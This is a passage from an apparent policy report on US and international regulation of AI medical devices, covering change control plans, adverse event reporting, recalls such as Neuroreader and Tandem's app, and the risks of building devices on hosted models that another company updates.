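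A plan also belongs to the version of the device that the FDA authorised with it. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of an industry webinar, officials explained that a company making a significant change outside its plan must submit the modified device and establish the plan again. The company then summarises the changes it has already made under the old plan, but the FDA does not intend to review those changes again. For a 510(k) device, the FDA may first learn of the changes from this summary, because in its guidance it otherwise asks the maker only to document each change in its own records and inform users.

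### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The earliest of these plans dates from the third quarter of 2023, but Caption Guidance had one in 2020, before the study period.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90% of the plans had a public list of the planned changes, 83% a public description of the protocol, 74% a public plan for notifying users and 72% a public impact assessment. All four elements were public for 31 devices (72%). The FDA expects every plan to include an impact assessment, so the missing ones are probably missing only from the public summaries, but hospitals that buy those devices still cannot see them.

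Where makers reported how they would notify users, 70% planned to change the labelling or instructions, 33% to show a notice in the software, 30% to contact customers directly and 18% to publish release notes. Just over half planned to use at least two of these methods. A hospital that relies on revised instructions alone might easily miss an update. The study counted plans regardless of how often companies had used them, if at all.

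### Why so few

Dabek and colleagues found that makers with differing levels of experience could get plans authorised, so inexperience is an unlikely barrier. They conclude that the barriers remain unidentified. Published evidence suggests several possible ones.

Timing probably accounts for some of the gap. The FDA finished its guidance in December 2024, with only a year of the study period left. Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, a trade press article, had suggested that device companies might wait and see. A company that already has a device on the market also needs a new 510(k) to add a plan, so it can avoid an extra submission by including the plan in its next ordinary one. Updates usually come after about 17 months, so a device authorised in December 2024 would have reached that submission around May 2026, after the study period ended. If timing is the main reason,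 the share of devices with plans should rise noticeably in counts for 2026 and 2027.

Cost may also discourage makers from using these plans. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, warns that plans take extra preparation, raise initial costs and may delay a product's launch. To avoid the delay, it suggests adding the plan to the first submission after the initial one. The maker spends the time and money at the start but benefits only if it later makes the planned changes. Innolitics' *PCCPs*, a consultancy's guide, advises makers to expect the FDA to want a great deal of detail, and says that a plan that adds little value may not yet be worth pursuing.

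A plan for retraining may have little value for many companies, because they may mostly want to sell new features. Makers in Wu and colleagues' study added prediction tasks far more often than they reported retraining, and a new task usually takes a device beyond its authorised purpose and so beyond any plan. Some smaller improvements need only a letter to file, so they don't need a plan either. But the study covers a period when nearly every significant retraining needed its own submission, and plans are supposed to remove that expense.

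The count also leaves out plans that makers proposed and then dropped. When the FDA and a maker cannot resolve their disagreements over a plan, the agency may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. A company that needs to start selling has good reason to do so. Without figures on withdrawn plans, nobody outside the agency can tell whether devices lack plans because makers did not propose them or because the FDA did not agree to them.

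*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the FDA denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices from 510(k) review, and interprets the denial as confirming that the agency prefers to handle later changes through change plans. FDA officials said at the January 2025 webinar that the guidance applies to generative AI devices but contains no specific recommendations for them. A maker that builds on another company's model also has the difficulty of planning for changes it does not control.

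### Plans outside the United States

The IMDRF recommends the same three parts as the FDA, though it calls the protocol a "change plan". It also repeats the five principles that the FDA, Health Canada and the UK regulator published together in 2023, under which a plan should stay within defined bounds, be based on risk assessment and evidence, be transparent to users, and take account of the product's whole life. The IMDRF applies them to all medical device software, with or without AI. It also gives a fuller standard for acceptance criteria, which should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. Fibresolve's ten-point margin is quantitative and statistically sound, but lung specialists would have to judge whether it is clinically meaningful.

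None of this binds any country, and the IMDRF acknowledges that some regulators do not accept plans. Others may allow small revisions to a plan without fresh permission, or forbid local changes. A company that sells in several countries may be free to release an update in one while waiting for permission in another. It then has to maintain two versions or hold the update back everywhere, and either choice makes a plan less useful. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider defined in advance do not need a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

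The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has run a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock since 2024. In it, the agency and a few makers use real products to work through problems that existing rules handle badly. The sandbox helps the agency decide what to require, but taking part does not authorise a product or a change plan.

Since September 2020, Japan's IDATEN scheme has let makers ask the regulator to confirm a plan for later improvements to a device. When a maker carries out a change from the plan, it notifies the regulator instead of applying for approval again. The Japanese regulator therefore learns of each planned change as it happens, whereas the FDA may not hear of a change to a 510(k) device until the next submission.

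## How are harms from AI devices reported, and what do the reports miss?

Once a device is on sale, the FDA learns about its failures largely from adverse event reports. Manufacturers and hospitals file these to tell the agency that a device may have contributed to harm, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. The FDA published the core rules, 21 CFR Part 803, in 1995. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the system back to hardware such as stents and hip implants, which tend to fail in ways that people notice.

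### Who must report, and by when

Under the current rule, a device's maker must report when it learns, from any source, that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to either if it happened again. The maker must then investigate the event and fill gaps in what the hospital sent (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*).

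The definitions are broad. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such impairment. A device can contribute to harm through its design, its labelling or a user's mistake. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended, which includes falling short of the claims on the label. Under *21 CFR Part 803*, the reporting deadline normally runs from the day any of the maker's employees learns of the event.

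The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* describes narrower duties for hospitals. They report deaths to both the FDA and the maker, but serious injuries only to the maker, or to the FDA if they do not know who made the device. They do not have to report malfunctions, and doctors' offices do not have to report anything. The deadlines in Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation are mostly shorter than the FDA's.

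| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Maker: 30 calendar days; hospital: 10 work days | Maker: 10 days |
| Serious injury | Maker: 30 calendar days; hospital: 10 work days | Maker: 10 days if unexpected, otherwise 15 |
| Malfunction that could cause death or serious injury | Maker: 30 calendar days; hospital: no duty | Maker: 15 days |
| Urgent danger to public health | Maker: 5 work days | Maker: 2 days |

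The EU leaves hospitals' reporting duties to national law. Under Article 88, manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could upset the balance of benefit and risk. This rule is closer to what is needed for software that learns, but it still depends on someone recognising each incident.

### What the public database contains

The FDA publishes the reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. The agency warns readers not to use it to calculate rates of harm, track them over time or compare products. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the database does not show how often people use each device. A report also does not prove that the device caused the harm.

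A malfunction also may not get its own entry, because since 2018 makers of certain devices have been able to send the FDA quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of devices in general that found the FDA had tolerated late or incomplete reports from some companies, and that this led to an undercount of at least 12,000 events.

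In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for adverse event reports on all the products it regulates, and planned for it to replace MAUDE in May. The new platform should make reports easier to search, but makers' duties stay the same (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026). The move may have taken longer than planned, since The Capitol Forum published its *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) in mid-July.

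For software that changes, the most awkward gap is that MAUDE has no specific field for the software version, although it has fields for the model, catalogue, lot and authorisation numbers. The version may still appear in the narrative, or in the device's identification code if the reporter supplies it. Fibresolve's maker could replace version 1 with version 2 under one authorisation, so a report that gave only the authorisation number would not show which version missed a patient's disease. Without the version, an analyst cannot tell whether an update made a product worse.

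The codes for describing a problem are also too coarse. The code for incorrect or imprecise results, for example, could apply to a drifting AI model or a faulty blood test. It was the most common code in reports that the FDA received between July and November 2026, with 256,015 uses, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. Reporters chose "Computer Software Problem" 14,779 times and a code meaning that no suitable code was available 11,516 times. These figures cover every kind of device.

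### Five more missed fractures

Suppose the invented program that detects wrist fractures has a sensitivity of 0.90 on release. A hospital then replaces its X-ray machines, and sensitivity there falls to 0.85, although the maker has not changed the program. Of every 100 patients with a fracture, the program now misses 15 instead of 10.

Nothing distinguishes the five extra patients from the ten the program would have missed anyway. In each case the program gave a clear answer in the usual time, with no error message. A doctor also looked at the X-ray and may have missed the same fracture. If the patient comes back weeks later with a wrist that has healed badly, the staff will probably conclude that the fracture was hard to see. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a protocol for a systematic review, lists among the reasons for poor reporting that people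 don't connect the harm with a device or don't know how to report it.

If one doctor does complain, the maker has to assess the complaint, and it should report the case if the patient's wrist is permanently damaged. But the report would describe a single missed fracture, and the FDA knew when it authorised the program that the program would miss about one in ten fractures.

A program that gives probabilities is harder still to judge. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. This may not be an error, because the device also implied a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. If it gave 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 had the disease, it would clearly be wrong. That fault is visible only across a group of patients, but hospitals report one patient at a time.

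Even a complete count of missed fractures might not show whether a program's sensitivity had fallen. A program whose sensitivity was still 0.90 would miss 15 or more of 100 fractures about 7% of the time by chance. Over 400 fractures, it would miss about 40, and it would miss 60 or more only about once in a thousand times. So 400 fractures would be enough to tell, but if one X-ray in five shows a fracture, the hospital would have to establish the right answer for about 2,000 X-rays. Nobody can do this calculation from MAUDE, because it contains only the misses that someone noticed and reported.

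Across hospitals that see 10,000 of these fractures a year, the same fall would still mean 500 more misses. Those misses might also be concentrated in one group. If they were all among the quarter of patients with the thinnest bones, the program would find only 70% of that group's fractures but still 90% of everyone else's. MAUDE has fields for a patient's age, sex and race, but it leaves out the patients whom the program diagnosed correctly, so those fields cannot show that the program works worse for one group.

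On a plain reading of Part 803, the fall in sensitivity might itself be a reportable malfunction if the label claims a sensitivity of 0.90 and further misses would be likely to cause serious injury. The regulation mentions trend analysis as one way a manufacturer's managers may learn of a danger that requires a five-day report. But the FDA does not generally require manufacturers of 510(k) devices to measure sensitivity at their customers' hospitals, and a company that never does so may not know of the fall and may therefore have nothing to report.

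### What the reports on AI devices show

Babic and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first systematic assessment of these reports for AI devices. They took the devices on the FDA's AI list that were authorised through the 510(k) and De Novo routes from 2010 to 2023 and linked them to reports in MAUDE. This gave them 823 devices and 943 reports: 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Malfunctions made up 91% of the reports, compared with 77% for devices without AI.

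Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes, with 319 reports, mostly of misidentified organisms. The other is DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, with 275, mainly about wrong readings. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this does not fit their table, in which the four device types with the most reports account for 82%. The high counts do not show that the two products are bad, since the products may have more users, or their makers may report problems more conscientiously.

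Many reports lack basic information. None of the 943 AI reports gave the location of the event, which was also missing from 90% of reports on devices in general. The date was missing from 32% of the AI reports and 22% of reports on devices in general, and the reporter's occupation from 30% and 13%. According to the study, 73% of the AI reports did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general, though its own counts for the AI reports (610 of 943) come to 65%. These gaps matter for AI because a model's accuracy can depend on where people use it and on which patients. Makers could not always fill these gaps. For example, DarioHealth recorded that one user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

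The researchers also read individual reports and found that the categories were often misleading. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither caller linked the death to the device. Many of the monitor's "malfunctions" were user errors, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. By contrast, a system hospitals use to monitor patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

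One of Babic and colleagues' examples is less convincing. A patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans, and later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. HeartFlow traced the false negative to an analyst's mistake, so they consider "injury" the wrong label. But Part 803 covers user error as well as software faults, and regulators would want to hear about a missed diagnosis followed by an emergency, whoever made the mistake.

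Babic's (2024) *Comment on "The Regulation of Medical AI"* summarises an earlier study by Ariel Dora Stern, published in a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, that compared AI devices with other devices. Stern started with more than 38,000 devices from the FDA's 510(k) database for 2010 to 2022 and kept about 31,000 in eight large medical specialties. She found about 8,500 with software by searching their documents, and 303 with AI by searching for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network".

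| Group | Devices | Adverse event reports | Reports per 100 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All devices in the sample | about 31,000 | just over 4,000 | 13 |
| Devices with software, including AI | about 8,500 | just over 1,000 | 12 |
| AI devices | 303 | 9 | 3 |

At face value, AI devices had about a quarter as many reports as software devices in general. Babic calls the result preliminary because the numbers are small, the period is short, and a missing report could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody reported it. The totals also look far too low for raw reports, because the FDA now receives hundreds of thousands in a few months. Stern may have counted devices with at least one report, or only certain reports. Her search terms would also miss AI devices whose documents used other words, which may be one reason the later study, which used the FDA's own list, found 943 reports.

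Other counts agree that most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for only 36 devices, 5.2% of those that the FDA cleared up to July 2023. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched more widely, looking up 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices that makers had published through regulators in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either for 826 of them (91%).

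A device without reports may be safe, may have few users, or may be failing unnoticed. Ren and colleagues' data suggest that some of these devices were failing unnoticed. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those 43 had no entry in either source. The researchers matched records by maker and device name, so they may have missed some. Even so, makers often seem to have found faults in ways other than through these reports.

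### Should makers have to monitor performance?

Babic and colleagues would keep the database but ask makers for more. Every quarter, a maker would tell the FDA whether it had significantly updated its training data or whether the conditions of use had substantially changed. It would also check whether similar patients get similar results, and assess performance in different groups of patients. For 510(k) devices with a pre-authorised change plan, the FDA would learn about updates from these reports long before the next submission. The reports would be less useful for drift that starts in a hospital, like the new X-ray machines, because the maker may not know about the change, as the researchers partly concede. They also suggest a standard label, like those on food, describing the patients on whom the maker trained and tested the model.

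*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy group, proposes monitoring only devices that give variable outputs and could seriously harm patients. For devices that adapt to new data, makers would periodically repeat the tests from the original submission, less often if results stayed stable. For devices whose outputs vary by design, hospitals would collect errors and signs of decline from their electronic records. Both sets of results would go into a registry shared by hospitals using the same device.

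The shared registry is the more valuable part of the proposal, because it could gather the hundreds of cases that a single hospital lacks. Repeating the original tests would catch a model whose performance had worsened as it updated itself. But a locked model would get the same score on the old test cases however much its patients had changed, so testing it would require new cases from hospitals, which the proposal allows but does not require. The proposal would also be voluntary. The FDA can order a maker to collect data on a marketed device under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but the agency describes that power as limited and has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

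On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it acknowledged that makers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It asked which measures and data sources people used, what triggered a closer look, and how they responded when performance declined. The document set no new requirements, and comments closed on December 1.

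Industry groups replied that existing rules were enough. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, urged the FDA "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI", as RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed the duties that already apply under ISO 13485, the quality standard in the US rule: collecting feedback, handling complaints, controlling faulty products and making improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that makers already study device logs and complaints. The American Hospital Association, however, wanted the FDA to add details on AI-specific risks, such as bias and drift, to reporting because the existing categories cover only malfunction, injury and death.

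The industry is right that a maker could monitor sensitivity under its existing quality system, and a careful one probably would. A separate framework might also duplicate work for devices whose performance hardly varies. But complaint handling starts only when someone complains, and in the fracture example that may never happen. The duty to collect feedback could fill this gap, but the maker largely decides how to collect it, and hospitals do not see the results. The FDA can check these processes during inspections. According to RAPS, complaint handling and feedback are among the most common problems inspectors have noted under the new quality rule, which weakens the case for relying on those two processes alone.

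The FDA has moved slowly towards monitoring. *From Bench to Bedside*, a law review article, notes that draft guidance from January 2025, before the agency's request for comment, advised that makers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that describes several ways to match monitoring to risk, and it received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has also made AI a guidance priority for fiscal 2027.

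In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the nonprofit ECRI, announced that it has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. ECRI has also expanded its own network for reporting device problems to include AI, and has begun to receive reports. Schabacker gave no timetable and named no participating hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

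## What happens when an AI device is recalled?

A manufacturer that finds a fault in a device already on sale usually has to act on the copies in use. In US law, this is a correction if the company fixes the product where it is, and a removal if it takes the product away to fix or destroy it. Either one is a recall if the product breaks an FDA-enforced law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* lists inspecting a device, adjusting its settings, relabelling it and monitoring patients as possible recall actions. A company can therefore recall a program by sending every hospital a new version, without taking anything back.

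A recalled device may stay in use throughout the recall, but even specialists can misunderstand the term. Ren and colleagues describe the recalled AI devices in their study as "formally withdrawn from the market".

### When an update is a recall

Whether an update is a recall depends largely on what the company promised. The FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) gives the example of a blood test sold with a sensitivity of 95%. If sensitivity falls to 90% and the maker changes the product to restore it, the FDA would generally treat the change as a recall. If the test still works as promised and the maker raises its sensitivity to 98%, the change is an "enhancement", though it may need a new submission to the FDA.

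By the same reasoning, if the maker of the wrist-fracture program found that sensitivity had dropped from the 0.90 on its label to 0.85 and retrained the program to restore it, the retraining would be a recall. The case is less clear if sensitivity has dropped only at the hospital with new X-ray machines, because the program is unchanged and the maker could argue that its claim never covered those machines. A detailed specification lets a maker fix many bugs without a new 510(k), but it also makes more of those fixes count as recalls than a vague one would, because it contains more claims that the device can fail to meet.

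A fix can count as a recall even if it doesn't need the FDA's permission. If the head-scan reader skips the last slice of long scans, its maker can correct the bug and document the change in its own files. But the maker would probably have to report the correction to the FDA as a recall, because the program failed to meet its specification and could have missed a bleed.

Under the definitions in the eCFR's *Subpart A—General Provisions* and the FDA's guidance, fixes to a finished product fall into five groups.

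| What the maker does | Category | Report to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes a violation that could harm patients | Recall, class I or II | Within 10 working days |
| Fixes a violation unlikely to harm anyone | Recall, class III | Not required; the maker keeps a record |
| Improves a device that already meets its claims | Enhancement | Not required, unless the change reduces a risk to health |
| Fixes a trivial violation, such as a wrong address on a label | Market withdrawal | Not required |
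| Fixes copies that never left its control | Stock recovery | Not required |

### From discovery to closure

A maker that discovers a fault must first judge how dangerous it is. The FDA also makes its own health hazard evaluation. According to its *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, the agency considers whether the product has already hurt anyone, which patients face the greatest risk, and how serious and likely the harm is.

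If the maker corrects or removes the device to reduce a risk to health, it must send the FDA a report within 10 working days of starting. The eCFR's *§ 806.10 Reports of corrections and removals* requires the report to include the product and its identifying numbers, the events that led to the correction, any injuries, the number of devices, customers' names and addresses, and copies of what the maker told them. A maker that has already sent the information as an adverse event report does not have to send it again.

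The 10 days run from the start of the correction, whereas the deadlines for adverse event reports run from the day the maker learns of the event. A maker that knows about a fault and does nothing therefore never faces the 10-day deadline, though it may be breaking other rules.

The FDA then decides whether the action is a recall and how serious the risk is. In a class I recall, there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. In class II, the harm may be temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In class III, harm is unlikely. The company can start fixing the product before the FDA decides, so customers often hear about a recall before it has been classified.

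The company's letter to customers should identify the product, explain the fault and the hazard, tell customers what to do and give them a way to reply. The FDA's instructions for these letters date from when devices were mostly hardware, and still mention telegrams and bold red type. The company also proposes how many customers it will contact again to check that they received the letter and acted on it. These effectiveness checks can cover every customer, 10% of them, 2%, or none. The company sends the FDA progress reports during the recall, generally every two to four weeks. The FDA terminates the recall once it is reasonable to assume that the company has corrected or removed the product.

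Nearly all recalls are voluntary, meaning the company starts them, but the reporting duty is still compulsory. If a company refuses to act and the device will probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distribution and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using the device. The company can ask for a hearing, and the FDA may then extend the order to a full recall, though it has rarely needed to.

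The nearest equivalent in the European Union is a field safety corrective action, which a manufacturer takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident. Under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer normally reports the action to the national authority before starting it, but can act first if the danger is urgent. It informs customers through a field safety notice, which national regulators publish. Ren and colleagues found 179 different notices concerning 39 of their 903 devices.

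### When the maker sees no fault

All these steps depend on the company accepting that it has a fault to fix. The FDA's warning letter *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023) concerns the Zio AT, which records a patient's heart rhythm, sends possible arrhythmias to a monitoring centre and uses software to analyse them. Each device could send only 100 events flagged by the patient and 500 detected by the system, and after that it stopped sending data for review. Inspectors found complaints about the limit going back to at least 2019. The complaints revealed two deaths, as well as significant arrhythmias that nobody had reported to physicians. iRhythm argued that the limit was part of the design and so not a fault. The FDA answered that devices were reaching the limit more often than intended, which made it a fault.

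iRhythm reported a correction only after the inspection, which took place in July and August 2022. The FDA also found that the company had skipped a health hazard evaluation that its own procedures required, and had underestimated the chance of injury in another. It had changed a detection algorithm in 2019 without a new 510(k), in the FDA's view wrongly. Even the start of the recall is uncertain. The warning letter dates it to September 1, 2022, which would make the company's report of October 5 late. RegDataLab's *Z-0183-2023*, a copy of the FDA's recall data, gives September 28, which would make the report punctual. The recall was class II and covered 1,443 units, and the remedy was new labelling.

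Smaller software fixes can also go unreported. The consultant Devine quotes a warning letter about a company that updated all 16 of a customer's units in August 2015 to stop them locking up. According to the letter, the company did not tell the FDA until November. The agency classified the update as a class II recall.

### Recalls among 950 AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched all 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recall events between them. The paper counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault in a component shared by several products could count several times. The recalled devices averaged three events each, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so a few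 devices had many more than the average.

Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause of recalls, with 109 events. Another 44 events involved delayed or lost functions, 14 involved physical hazards and 13 involved biochemical hazards. The study relied on the causes that manufacturers gave, and a wrong measurement can come from a sensor or an ordinary programming mistake as easily as from a trained model. It therefore provides little evidence of how often the AI itself was at fault.

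Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of authorisation, about double the rate that earlier research had found for 510(k) devices in general. These early events were concentrated in roughly 30 devices, so an estimated 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year. An estimated 91.8% had none in their first five years. The 43% probably overstates the share of recalls that come early over a device's whole life, because many products on the list were only a year or two old, so any recall they had was early.

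Devices with no clinical validation reported in their public FDA summaries averaged 3.4 recalls each, against 1.9 for those tested on past data and 2.0 for those tested in prospective trials, which follow new patients. After adjusting for company type, specialty and period of authorisation, Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds of those from private companies (2.4 to 14.6). Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units.

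Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pushing listed companies to launch too quickly. That is possible, but their cross-sectional study, a snapshot of existing records, cannot show it. Listed companies probably sell more units, so more people have a chance to notice a fault, and they may have larger departments for finding and reporting faults. They may also make more devices that include hardware. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of AI devices combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference.

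The link between missing validation and recalls has similar problems. A company that skips clinical tests may be careless in other ways that cause the recalls, and a test missing from a public summary may still have taken place. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank after adjustment for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Missing validation is probably a sign of some extra risk, but how much is unclear.

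Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective tests or grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second idea has the advantage of producing evidence that could settle the question.

### One recall from start to finish

Neuroreader is a program that measures brain structures on MRI scans. According to Innolitics, it compares each patient's volumes with a reference database, adjusting for age, sex and head size. The FDA cleared it on February 4, 2015, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K140828*. Its Danish maker, Brainreader, later distributed version 2.4 with a different reference database from the one the FDA had reviewed. Using the wrong database can mislead a doctor even if every measurement is right. For example, if the people in it had smaller brain structures on average, a patient's shrunken structure could look normal.

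The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Neuroreader Medical Image Processing Software* (2021) contains the rest of the history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Not recorded | Brainreader releases version 2.4 with the wrong database |
| December 14, 2020 | Brainreader emails customers an "urgent medical device correction" |
| January 29, 2021 | The FDA creates the public record, as a class II recall |
| August 12, 2021 | The FDA terminates the recall |

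The recall covered 43 sites. The software runs in the cloud, so Brainreader could upgrade them without sending anyone to a hospital. The upgrade, version 2.5, restored the cleared database. Brainreader asked customers to return a form acknowledging the notice and told distributors to stop selling version 2.4. Because the sites did not have to install anything, collecting replies and the FDA's review probably took up most of the eight months.

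That delay is relevant to another of Lee and colleagues' findings, that 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. The fault may or may not still be there while a recall is open. In February 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of an iPhone app that works with its insulin pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, which could drain the pump's battery and stop insulin delivery. The company had received 224 reports of injuries by April 15, according to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*.

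Tandem told customers to install version 2.7.1, but in August it reported that batteries might still be draining too fast. It released version 2.8.2 on August 20, and in October it told customers to delete and reinstall the app. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024) attributes the fault to a software design change and lists 85,863 copies. If the FDA had closed the recall when the first patch came out, it would have done so five months too soon.

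Wrong results may also remain after software is fixed. Philips runs a service that processes heart recordings from patients at home. From July 2022 to July 2024 one analysis step was switched off, so technicians never reviewed some recordings, including some that should have prompted a warning to the doctor. Restoring the step protected only later patients, so in December 2024 Philips offered to reprocess the old recordings of patients whose doctors asked, and left it to the doctors to tell those patients. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists 109 reported injuries and two deaths. Brainreader's recall record mentions no such review of past scans, so a patient whose report used the wrong database may never have heard about the error.

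### What the public record shows

The Neuroreader entry lists the product's name, the faulty version, the reason for the recall, the remedy, the number of sites and the dates. This is more useful to a hospital than an adverse event report in MAUDE, which has no field for the software version. A hospital that used version 2.4 could tell from this entry alone that its old reports might be wrong.

It could not tell how long the fault had lasted or how many patients' results it had changed. When the recall closed, the FDA still listed the cause as "Under Investigation by firm". The numbers are also hard to compare across recalls, because the FDA counts sites for Neuroreader and apps for Tandem. For the Philips service, the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) lists about 130,000 units and 41,282 customers, but only one copy of the software. Totals such as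 Lee and colleagues' 935,063 units recalled for diagnostic or measurement errors may therefore combine counts of very different things.

A recall may also take years to enter the public record. The maker of nordicTumorEx, an image-processing program, started a correction in December 2014, but the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall nordicTumorEx 1.0* (2018) dates the public record to May 2018. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Recalls*, since January 2017 the agency has been able to post an action before reviewing it. This should shorten the wait when a company reports on time. Anyone can also request a company's report on a correction, though the FDA first removes trade secrets and personal information. A maker that decides a fix does not need a report must record its reasons and keep them for two years beyond the device's expected life. FDA staff can ask to see that record, but hospitals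 and patients have no right to see it.

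## What if a device runs on a model that another company updates?

In the recalls described above, the company that had to fix the device also controlled its software. A company that builds a device on a hosted general-purpose model has much less control. The provider decides when to change the weights, what the filters block, what the model refuses to answer and when to retire a version. The device maker must still show the FDA that the finished product is safe and effective, and must report and correct its faults.

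Suppose a company sells a program that reads the messages patients send to a clinic after surgery and moves urgent ones to the top of a nurse's list. The program sends each message to a model hosted by another company. That provider tightens a filter meant to stop people from getting advice about overdoses. A patient then writes that she has taken twice her dose of painkillers and feels very sleepy. The device company has changed nothing, but its program cannot rank the message because the filter blocks the request. Unless the company planned for refusals, the message may stay at the bottom of the list.

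The FDA's ordinary rules fit this case badly. A maker uses the software flowchart when it is considering a change, but here it may not know that the model has changed. In the US quality system, a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative device's performance may shift without any distinct change, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. If the program no longer does what its label claims, the maker's repair may count as a recall, even though another company caused the problem. If the provider retires the model, the maker has to replace the core of its program, which would probably require a new 510(k).

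So far the problem affects very few authorised devices. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025. In UpDoc, a language model handles the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol and supervised by a clinician. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, has since reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc was not yet on sale. UpDoc's design limits the damage a model update can do, because a new model could change how the product talks but not the protocol. The new model could still misunderstand a patient's answer and pass the wrong information to the protocol.

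### How long a hosted version lasts

OpenAI will shut down its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, about 16 months after its release. The median time between an AI device's authorisation and its next update is 17 months, so a device maker using this snapshot would have to change models before it would normally go back to the FDA.

The usable period is even shorter, because development and review take up part of it. A company that started building on the snapshot when it came out and had its device cleared eight months later would have had about two months of sales before OpenAI's six-month notice of retirement was due. A device on the premarket approval route would be worse off, because a new model would probably need a 180-day supplement, which could use up the whole notice period and leave no time to choose and test the model.

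Other versions may last longer, and a maker can shorten its delays by preparing early for the next model. But a maker that uses an alias may get no warning, and one that uses a preview model may get only two weeks' notice.

### Technical defences

A device maker can protect itself in several ways, each with a gap.

| Defence | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
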